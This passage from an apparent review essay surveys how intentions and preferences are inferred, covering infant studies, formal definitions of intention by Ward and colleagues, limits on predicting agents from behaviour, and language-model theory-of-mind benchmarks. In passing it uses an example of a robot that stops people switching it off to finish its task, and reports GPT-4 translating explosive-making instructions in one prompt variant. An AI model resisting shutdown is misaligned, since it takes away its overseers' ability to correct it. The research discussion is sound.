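Jacob, in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?*, explains the case by distinguishing levels of intention. A motor intention guides the hand. A prior intention comes from the person's beliefs and desires, and she can usually say what it is. The same motor intention can serve many prior ones. Pressing a switch can serve the intention to turn the light on or to turn it off, depending on whether it is already on. When Jill points at her watch at a party, she may want Bill to understand that she would like to leave, or that her watch is wrong. (The levels resemble the descriptions that Anscombe's man at the pump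 gave of his action.)

The surgeon's movements are identical because the story is set up that way, but real movements often vary with their purpose. People reach for a glass differently when they are going to throw it than when they are going to put it down. So movement can be evidence of intention, but only for someone who already knows which movements tend to go with which purposes.

The argument also covers only movement, but observers normally see much more. Suppose that one in 10,000 operations like this is Mr Hyde's. Watching the hands doesn't change that probability, because both men would move in the same way. The observer then notices that the patient is awake. If this happens by accident in one in 100,000 of Dr Jekyll's operations, but happens in all of Mr Hyde's, the odds are now 10 to 1 that she is watching Mr Hyde. She can infer this because she knows that surgeons want to spare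 their patients pain and know how to do it.

Jacob makes a similar point about a brain-imaging study that researchers had taken as evidence for the mirror-neuron theory. Participants watched films of a hand grasping a mug on a table that was either set for tea or ready to be cleared. A brain region thought to be rich in mirror neurons responded more strongly when the setting suggested drinking than when it suggested cleaning. Jacob replies that viewers could have inferred the intention from the table before the hand moved, and that this knowledge could have caused the extra activity.

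### What infants infer

Infants seem to attribute goals long before they could understand an explanation of the idea. In experiments by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants between five and eight months old watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Sometimes the hand took its old path, which now led to the other toy, and sometimes it took a new path to the same toy. Infants look longer at what they don't expect, and they looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy. They had apparently paid more attention to what the hand was reaching for than to how it moved. When a rod touched the toy instead of a hand, infants did not show this difference in looking time.

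György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation with no hand in it, in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. The experimenters then took the barrier away, and the small circle either jumped as before or moved in a straight line. These infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Other infants, who had first watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, showed no such difference. In a later study the researchers found the effect at nine months. Jacob thinks it very unlikely that infants do this by rehearsing the movements, since a circle doesn't move as a body does.

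These infants behaved as if they expected an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, given the obstacles, which is roughly what an inverse planner assumes. They seemed to consider which routes were available, treating the same jump as reasonable when the barrier blocked the direct path and odd when it didn't.

But a goal in this sense is much less than an intention. Jacob gives the example of someone picking up an apple, who may be about to eat it, give it to her daughter, throw it away or draw it. Woodward's infants might expect a hand to reach for the apple again without knowing what the person will do with it. Neither experiment included a side effect that an agent foresaw but did not want, so neither can show whether infants distinguish intended effects from foreseen ones. Infants may not even need to attribute mental states to respond as they did. Gergely and Csibra themselves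 proposed that infants may simply relate an action to its end and to the obstacles in the way.

Jacob describes another study that comes closer to social intentions. Twelve-month-olds watched a circle climb a slope while one shape seemed to help it and another to hinder it, and they preferred the helper. This suggests that they cared how one agent's behaviour affected another's goal. It doesn't show that they thought the helper meant to help, since a shape that pushed the circle uphill by accident could have moved the same way.

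### What would make the act pointless

Under the first definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 10, his garage at 4 and Alice's car at 1. Starting the fire is then worth 5 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

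| What we guarantee even if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| He receives the insurance payment | 10 | Yes, because doing nothing is now at least as good as the fire |
| Alice's car is wrecked | −1 | No, because he would still start the fire |
| Lightning destroys the garage, and the insurer pays | 6 | Yes, as a means to the payment |

Bob foresaw the damage to the car as clearly as the payment, but only the payment and the means to it gave him a reason to act. The definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and includes side effects that the person is almost certain to cause, so someone who blows up a plane for the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

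The definition needs two refinements, the first for people who act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the gift costs 3, so giving is worth 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 2 and she would still give, but if she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth 4 and she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would change her decision if they were guaranteed. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, does not.

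The second refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive but a submarine heads there by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did. So the definition applies to outcomes in particular circumstances.

The full definition uses a causal influence model, a diagram of an agent's decision, the chance events around it and the outcomes the agent values, with a rule for how each depends on the others. The main condition is

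EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in W)

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is another policy it could have followed, and EU is expected utility. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the circumstances in which we fix them. The right-hand side is the expected utility of π̂ if, in those circumstances, the outcomes in Y were as they would have been under π. If that is at least as high as the expected utility of π, then the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂ was to bring about Y. Y and W must be as small as possible.

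An agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a causal path from its decision, through the outcome, to something it values. The means to a valued end therefore count as intended. For example, a robot that stops people switching it off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay switched on.

The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. On his way to murder his uncle, Louis loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He does not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian is somebody else. So to apply the definition, an observer needs to know the agent's beliefs, values and available policies, which are what a preference learner is trying to find out.

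### Changing the circumstances

Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition that does not mention beliefs or values. An agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway. This test distinguishes the two surgeons. If the patient recovers completely just before the first cut and the surgeon learns of this, Dr Jekyll will not operate, which shows that he intended the recovery, but Mr Hyde will still go ahead.

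They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the earlier one if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered version of its circumstances and departs from the alternative policy only when this makes it strictly better off. The more closely a system meets these conditions, the more reasonable it is to trust the test.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show why watching behaviour is not enough to infer intentions. The player has to reach a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained a program on such levels, then put the coin directly in front of it. It ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so by the behavioural test, getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its run. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route. Nobody could have distinguished the two aims by watching the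 default levels, because running to the end and running to the coin were the same behaviour there. We can separate them only by breaking the connection between the act and one of its effects. This sometimes happens by chance, as when lightning strikes Bob's garage the night before his planned fire and he puts the matches away, but an observer has to wait for such an event.

Changing the circumstances can also change the agent. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. They suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.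 The same thing could happen with people. If someone tells Bob that the insurer will pay whether or not the garage burns, he may decide not to burn it because he realises that somebody knows his plan.

People also often fail to choose the best policy. Someone who rarely reconsiders her plans, as Bratman thinks is sensible, may carry on after her reason for acting has gone, and the test would then miss her intention. It would also be unethical to try the test on Mr Hyde.

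### How people judge intentions

Yet people judge intentions all the time without changing anything. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model of these judgments. It works out a person's best plan, removes one or more effects from her decision problem, and checks whether the best plan changes. According to the model, she intends the smallest set of effects whose removal would change the plan.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can switch it to a side track where it will kill one man. If the five were not there, he would leave the switch alone, so he intends to save them. If the one man were not there, he would still throw it, so the man's death is a side effect. Suppose instead that the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. Without him there would be no point in throwing the switch, so Hank intends the trolley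 to hit him, though not to kill him. Earlier research found that people consider throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop case, and the difference in intention could explain why.

The model also covers plans with several steps. In one example, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. If Hank throws the first switch, he sends the trolley toward the five. An observer who evaluated this act by itself would think it monstrous, but it makes sense if Hank intends to throw the second switch too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to find the first throw acceptable for this reason, but left the experiment for later.

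They did test how people infer intentions from a single act. A hundred online participants read stories in which Hank threw the switch, with one, two or five strangers or his brother on each track, in eleven combinations. They said whether the act was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track or to save those on the main one, and how much he valued loved ones compared with strangers. In every combination, participants were more likely to think he had acted to save than to kill. They most often suspected him of wanting to kill when he saved no more people than he killed or sent the trolley towards his brother.

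The model assumes from the start that people rarely want to kill, and uses Bayes' rule to infer Hank's desires, moral norms and intention together. Its predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters, and at 0.95 with three. The researchers don't report testing the same parameter values on other set-ups, so the match may partly result from fitting the parameters to these answers. The stories also told participants exactly what each switch would do and who would die, which real observers often don't know.

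This model mostly agrees with that of Ward and colleagues, although it deletes an effect and theirs guarantees it. Ward and colleagues object to a later definition by Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner because it lets an agent intend things the agent cannot influence. For example, suppose a video app earns more the longer people watch. Under that definition, the app could intend that a user fall asleep with a video running, even if nothing it does affects when he falls asleep.

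### What an observer can predict

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer could learn about an AI system's beliefs, and how well she could predict its decisions in a new environment, if she could only watch it but could do so for as long as she liked. The assumptions are generous. The AI acts on a model of the world and always makes the decision that this model rates best. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where she watches it, a condition the paper calls grounding. She also sees the circumstances, the decisions and how well each one turned out by the AI's own standard.

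In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Of every five patients, two have a certain blood pressure. B helps both of them, and A helps one. Each treatment also helps one of the other three, so B helps three patients in five, A helps two, and the AI chooses B. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that value. The AI's choice now depends on what it believes about the other three patients.

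| What the AI believes about the other three once they take the second drug | Patients A would help | Patients B would help | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would help none of them and B would help two | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| A would help all three and B would help none | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done. Watching it treat a million more patients under the old conditions would not help, because none of them would show what the second drug does.

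Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in changed circumstances like these. She can do so when the best case for that decision is worse than the worst case for another. Suppose 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and B helped all of them while A helped half. After the change, B would help at least 90% of patients. A would help at most 55%, made up of the 45% it is known to help and the 10% whose response is unknown. She could be certain that the AI would choose B. Watching the AI in several environments with different changes narrows the possibilities further. But if she knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, she cannot rule out any decision.

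Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in the familiar environment. Suppose the AI counts a decision as fair if the patient would have done just as well had he belonged to a different group. Its behaviour can never show whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, because the belief is about a situation that did not occur. Observers therefore cannot confirm or refute an intention to be fair in this sense. The data do narrow down what the AI believes about the harm it causes.

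Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions by letting the AI's beliefs be slightly wrong, its decisions be slightly worse than the best, or its real aim differ somewhat from the results the observer records. Each change makes the predictions less precise. If the observer can assume nothing about how the real aim relates to those results, she can predict nothing about new circumstances.

The theorems concern AI systems, but the proofs don't depend on how an agent thinks, so they should also apply to people who meet the assumptions. People generally don't meet them. Ben in the mislabelled shop, for example, had false beliefs about what he was taking, and nobody could see how much he enjoyed it. Without the assumptions, more explanations of a person's behaviour remain possible, so we should be able to infer even less from her behaviour alone about what she will do in new circumstances.

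In practice we predict strangers fairly well because we don't treat every explanation that fits as a serious possibility. A nurse who wants to know which treatment Dr Jekyll will choose after the hospital introduces the second drug can draw on what doctors generally believe about it, which she learned from textbooks and colleagues and not from watching him. She can also ask him, and may learn something she couldn't learn from any number of his past operations, such as that he thinks the drug makes treatment B useless. But she has to assume that he is sincere, which would be a mistake with Mr Hyde.

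## Whether machine learners attribute motives as people do

People make sense of strangers partly because they already know what surgeons, students and dinner guests usually want. Since 2018 researchers have tested whether machines can do the same, mostly by comparing the beliefs and desires that machines attribute to others with those that people do.

### From simulated agents to false-belief stories

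*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes how Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of several kinds of simulated agent with different preferences and ways of acting. The network could then predict what a new agent would probably do from only a few of its actions. Later critics worried that such networks succeed through shortcuts, meaning regularities in the examples that have nothing to do with minds.

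The Baby Intuitions Benchmark of 2021 let researchers compare neural networks with infants, using short animations much like those in the infant studies. Eleven-month-olds expected a figure to pursue an object rather than a place, and to take an efficient route to it. The neural networks tested alongside them did not show the same expectations. In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported solving the benchmark with a Bayesian model related to inverse planning.

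Psychologists test children with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to language models and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in them. Tomer Ullman then made trivial changes to the stories. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model he tested still answered that she thought it held chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. Gelpí and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that small changes can drastically reduce the share of correct answers.

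In a 2024 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) adopts that paper's distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others think and do, and functional theory of mind, which is using those predictions to make sensible decisions. Question-and-answer tests measure only the literal kind, and they may measure it poorly, because a model has probably read many stories like Sally and Anne's and may recognise the plot.

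A good score can therefore mean that a machine gives the same answers as people, that it still does so when the wording, setting or rules change, or that it can use its attributions when it acts. A preference learner needs all three abilities because it has to help people in new situations.

### Keeping track of who knows what

A model can pass a false-belief test such as the Sally-Anne test and still be wrong about other beliefs in the story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should expect Alice to believe, as he does, that the ball is still in the box.

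They therefore had a range of open and proprietary models list the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories, and then label each belief, for instance by whether it was true and who else had access to the information. The best model scored about 62 out of 100 on the lists, where 100 would mean finding every belief on the reference list and adding no others. The best accuracy on the labels was about 86%. Models had the most trouble working out which facts each character knew, and less trouble with the plot.

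These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people's lists would agree. The reference lists also come mostly from a language model. People annotated 21 other stories by hand, and the researchers used those annotations to choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the annotator for the 895 stories. A model whose list differed from Claude's lost points even if its reading was reasonable.

Rocca and colleagues avoided familiar plots by using a game. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows, and both players know who has been told what.

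| Who knows the other's profession | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Fourteen models each played ninety games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations, but when neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The other thirteen were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their success rates were mostly only 20 to 30% when one player knew more than the other. They often acted as if their partner knew what they knew.

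The researchers have not yet tested pairs of people, who might not think of "bicycle" either. The test used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have made the intended answers easier for it to find. The results do show a large gap between this model and the smaller ones. Google has since announced a newer flagship model.

### Acting on what others believe

Two other studies compared machines directly with people on tasks that required acting on beliefs about others. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which a player has to outguess an opponent. "Mentalization" means using theory of mind.

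In each round of their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participant always plays the employee. The employer is a program designed to predict what the employee expects it to do, so a player who settles into a habit does badly. Sixty-seven people and at least about fifty copies of each model played 150 rounds. Some copies had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

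| Player | Average payoff per round | Payoff when predicting the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Without help, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 once it had to predict what the employer would do. Without that instruction, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds. It evidently could reason about the employer to some extent, but did not do so until told to.

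The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names, against opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the other player. GPT-5 scored above the human average against every opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people and DeepSeek did worse. But when the researchers fitted formal models of reasoning to the choices, one model described GPT-5 best and another described people best, so GPT-5 probably did not reach its higher score by doing what people do. The researchers collected the machine data between August and October 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

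Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally story. The participant has to give a character a particular belief by moving people and objects between rooms, instead of answering a question about what the character believes. To make Liam believe falsely that a file is in the office, for example, the participant can let him see it there, send him out and then move it. The test had 120 goals, each set in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

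GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the forty human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Sonnet 4.5, and two older, smaller Claude models did much worse. The logic of the tasks was the same in every setting, but every model's performance varied more across settings than people's did. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, so the human group was somewhat select.

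Slater and colleagues also gave the models an ordinary question-and-answer version of each task. When the goal included a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer. For GPT-5 the researchers found no significant difference. A gap between knowing and doing was therefore real for several models of 2025, but not for all of them. (All the models, like the people, were better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones.)

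### Predicting what people will choose

In these tasks, the goals are given, and the rules or the story establish who saw what. But someone who wants to learn another person's preferences often has only that person's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models available in spring 2024 on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from choices.

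For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems from an existing data set. In each problem, at least fifteen people had chosen between two gambles. A typical problem is whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options have an expected value of $5. If the certain amount were $4.50, someone who maximised expected value would always gamble, but many people would take the $4.50.

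The next table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. As before, 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the choices or predictions | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with maximising expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | not applicable | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.80 |
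| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but people did so much less often. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked models to choose as if they were participants. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions didn't closely match either people's choices or the expected-value rule, and GPT-4 Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to take the probabilities into account. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

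"Rational" here means maximising expected value, so the models assumed an attitude to risk that many people do not have. Suppose Ben turns down a 50% chance of £100 for a certain £45. He may simply dislike risk, which is a preference, not a mistake. An assistant that expects him to maximise expected value would have to conclude that he was careless or misunderstood the odds, and might take the gamble for him next time.

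### Inferring preferences from choices

For the inferences, Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. The items were sweets in one version and electric shocks in the other, where "liking" X meant minding it less.

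The two versions call for different inferences from the same choices. Suppose each sweet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, and each shock −1 or −3. A group's value is the sum of its items' values, and she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The table gives the probability that X is one of the better items, meaning a sweet worth 3 or a shock worth −1.

| What she chose | Sweets | Shocks |
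|---|---|---|
| X instead of A | 69% | 69% |
| X instead of A and B together | 78% | 57% |

Giving up two sweets for one is good evidence that a person likes X, but accepting one shock to avoid two is weak evidence of this, because almost anybody would do it. An observer who knew only that giving up more means liking X more would misjudge the choice between shocks.

The models compared the 47 choices in pairs (1,081 pairs), and the researchers turned their answers into a ranking. Comparing pairs and randomly shuffling the items and options made it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the original study. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. The smaller Llama model's correlations were 0.66 and 0.53. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

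GPT-4o's high correlation for shocks is good evidence that it used the meaning of the choices as well as their form. Its ranking of the shocks was closer to people's (0.87) than to either of the two best formulas for an ideal reasoner (0.68 and 0.74). People's rankings departed from the formulas in a similar direction.

A model could be poor at predicting choices and good at interpreting them because the test of interpretation compared it with human observers. Jern and colleagues found that people interpret others' choices as almost perfectly rational, apart from some noise, although people's own choices are not. For sweets, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the ideal reasoner. A model that learned to interpret choices as people do would make the same assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text could strengthen this assumption, because editors remove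 mistakes and bad reasoning before publication.

The study did not test people's predictions about the same gambles, so it isn't clear how far the models' errors about gambles are also human errors. Earlier research found that people expect others to be more neutral towards risk than they are, which suggests that people may make similar errors. Newer models have since replaced all five tested, and this study cannot show whether the newer ones make the same assumption.

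If machine learners attribute motives as people do, preference learning would have the same problem that overestimating β causes. They would also agree with most human observers, so asking those observers to check the learners' conclusions would not reveal the error.

### Adding an inverse planner to a language model

A language model can propose explanations that nobody listed in advance, but it may weigh them badly. Gelpí and colleagues combined one with an inverse planner, which weighs explanations correctly but needs a list of them to start from. GPT-4o generated twenty hypotheses about someone's tastes and estimated how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis. A program then applied Bayes' rule to the estimates.

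They tested this on a variant of the food-truck task. A diner walks from one room, where she can see only an open Chinese restaurant, through a second room to a third. She cannot see until then whether the Japanese restaurant is open. She turns round and eats at the Chinese restaurant, although the Mexican one was open too. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, she probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, her walk does not fit any strong order of preference.

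The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican when the Japanese restaurant was closed. Each method made ten attempts, and all used GPT-4o and the same twenty hypotheses.

| Method | Probability given to the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's estimates combined by Bayes' rule | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o going through the same steps in a single answer | 11.9% |
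| Two methods that make GPT-4o reason or reflect repeatedly | 3.7% and 0.3% |
| GPT-4o answering directly | 1.2% |

When the restaurant was open, the combined method correctly gave that order a probability of only 0.3%. The two methods based on repeated reasoning instead raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food, because they gave too much weight to where she ended up and too little to her detour, much as a learner that only counts visits would.

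In a second study, with seven language models and ten routes, the combined method's probabilities always correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.94. The language models on their own did not reach a significant correlation with any prompt that simply asked for probabilities. But GPT-4o did just as well when it applied Bayes' rule itself, once the researchers had broken the problem into steps. Some of the smaller models needed the separate program. So doing the arithmetic outside the model helped less as the models improved.

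Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for this task. They argue that the model's answers should match people's because a Bayesian model matched people in the original food-truck experiment. That argument is plausible but indirect. The match was less clear in 300 scenarios from an existing benchmark, where they could compare the method with people. In each, someone searches a flat and the participant has to work out what she wants. People were right 74% of the time, the combined method (here with GPT-4) 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone 34%. People and the combined method had similar totals but quite different strengths. When the searcher had a false belief, people got 77% right and the combined method only 47%, but when she had just corrected her belief, the method got 80% right and people 65%.

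In another example, closer to everyday preference learning, a woman planning a surprise party for a colleague tries to learn what food the colleague likes by watching four of her meals. The colleague, whose choices another language model generated, likes Thai and Indian food but eats it only once. The other times she is ill, somewhere with few options, or finds her favourites unavailable. GPT-4o alone gave 62% probability to the colleague liking plain or comfort food, and 5% to the two correct hypotheses. Adding inverse planning raised the probability of the correct hypotheses to 37%.

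The method succeeded by predicting, for each meal, what someone who loved Thai food would have done in the same position. As with Ben's tea, her choosing soup is weak evidence of what she likes if she could not have had her favourite, but here the language model supplied the alternatives. However, the test used a single invented story, and the descriptions included the illness and the lack of options, which a real observer might not know about.

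### Writing a new planner for each situation

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave the language model a larger role. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small Google model, translates written instructions and a series of pictures of someone moving about into a formal description of the place, the possible actions, and what the person might want or believe. An inverse planner then does the inference.

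They compared the program's answers with people's on the original food-truck task and on a task from an earlier experiment, in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. Participants in that experiment had judged how much the astronaut valued each package and how hard he found each terrain. The table gives correlations between the program's answers and people's average answers.

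| Method | Truck beliefs | Truck desires | Value of packages | Cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the description, planner infers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o alone | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Baker and colleagues' handwritten model achieved 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires, after they left out five puzzling scenarios that this study kept. The automatically written descriptions did about as well on beliefs and somewhat worse on desires.

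The models that worked alone may have failed partly because they misread the pictures. To check, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the formal description as before but draw the conclusions itself, without the planner. Its correlations for the food trucks fell to 0.03 and 0.19. So a correct description was not enough, at least for this small model.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the answers would change when they should. In a maze game, a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. People and machines watched the same movements under different written rules. In one case, the player walks past the nearby keys towards another key. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that she wants gem B, since she would have needed the nearer keys for the others. If keys can be reused, gem A becomes just as likely, because that key would open both doors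 on the way to it.

People changed their judgement, and so did the program with the planner, but the models alone still chose gem B. Over all the mazes with reusable keys, o3's judgements had a correlation of 0.52 with people's, compared with 0.75 for the program and 0.80 between one half of the participants and the other. On the remaining mazes, including those with other rule changes such as keys that open doors of a different colour, o3 did about as well as the program, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.81.

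This study has important limits. All the scenes were grids, which the program read square by square. The researchers had to state rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, and o3's large lead over GPT-4o shows that results for a model working alone can quickly go out of date.

### Learning one customer's tastes

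Recognising that people in general would rather avoid two shocks is easier than learning what a particular person wants. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 past choices by a simulated customer and asked them to recommend what the customer would like most in 25 new situations. The researchers had set the customer's preferences, so they could calculate the best recommendation exactly.

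In each situation the customer spends 100 on two investments at different prices. One pays out in one state of the world and the other in a second, equally likely state. Her satisfaction is

U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1/(2 + d)

The function u flattens as money increases, and the faster it flattens, the more averse she is to risk. The number d measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight she puts on the worse outcome. With d at 0 both outcomes count equally, and with d at 0.5 the better one has a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6.

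Suppose the investments cost 4 and 5. A customer with typical risk aversion and d = 0 buys about 14.2 units of the cheaper one and 8.6 of the more expensive one, accepting some risk for a better average return. If d is 0.5, she buys 11.1 of each and receives the same amount whatever happens. She buys equal amounts until the more expensive investment costs more than 1 + d, or 1.5, times as much as the cheaper one. An adviser that accounted for her risk aversion but not her disappointment aversion would recommend a gamble she doesn't want.

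GPT-5 made roughly this mistake. For a customer with typical preferences, its recommendations were on average within 5% of the best ones after five past choices. They were no better after 125 choices, and they implied a value of d that stayed at zero. Over a wide range of customers, GPT-5 learned risk aversion much better than disappointment aversion. Gemini improved most for customers who were strongly averse to disappointment. Claude learned both traits across most of the range.

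With no past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest expected return, in line with the assumption that Liu and colleagues had found in older models. With a single past choice it went badly wrong, in some cases putting nearly everything into the more expensive investment at many different prices. This was bad advice for any customer, because the two states were equally likely. GPT-5 seems to have copied the customer's one choice without accounting for her possible reasons.

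Three standard machine-learning methods, which fit a pattern to the data with no prior information about customers, improved steadily for every type of customer. The past choices therefore contained enough information, but the language models did not use all of it. Kim and colleagues did not test human advisers, who might also have found 125 rows of prices and quantities hard to interpret. The customers were also easier to learn from than people are, because they never made mistakes and their options were always known.

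### What each position can claim

The evidence is strongest that language models attribute the same motives as people, at least when the situation is described in words and the models reason before answering. The evidence only partly supports their doing so when surface details change. GPT-4o adjusted when sweets were replaced by shocks, but o3 missed the effect of reusable keys. Where models had to act on what they inferred, the good results concern beliefs and short games with fixed rules. The nearest test with preferences is Kim and colleagues' work on recommendations, where the results depended heavily on the model. None of these experiments had a machine infer a real person's motives from her behaviour and then act for her.

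Armstrong can point out that every machine that did well relied on more than behaviour. Liu's models had learned from human writing, and the other successful programs used a planner that assumes people are roughly rational. His theorem with Mindermann would lead us to expect this. He can also note that none of the experiments on motives asked a machine to distinguish a lapse from a preference, as Evans and colleagues did with the donut shop, so the problem of Ben's Saturday cake is still open. But the results count against his earlier view that people would have to implant the theory deliberately, since nobody wrote a rule for GPT-4o about what a choice of electric shock reveals.

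Supporters of inverse planning can claim that adding it made the same language models much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from guessing to agreeing well with people, and GPT-4o stopped inferring that a sick colleague's soup was her favourite food. But the planner is no longer enough of a theory of mind by itself, because the language model now supplies the possible wants and actions that researchers used to write by hand. Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with current models to show that the planner is necessary and not just a temporary help.

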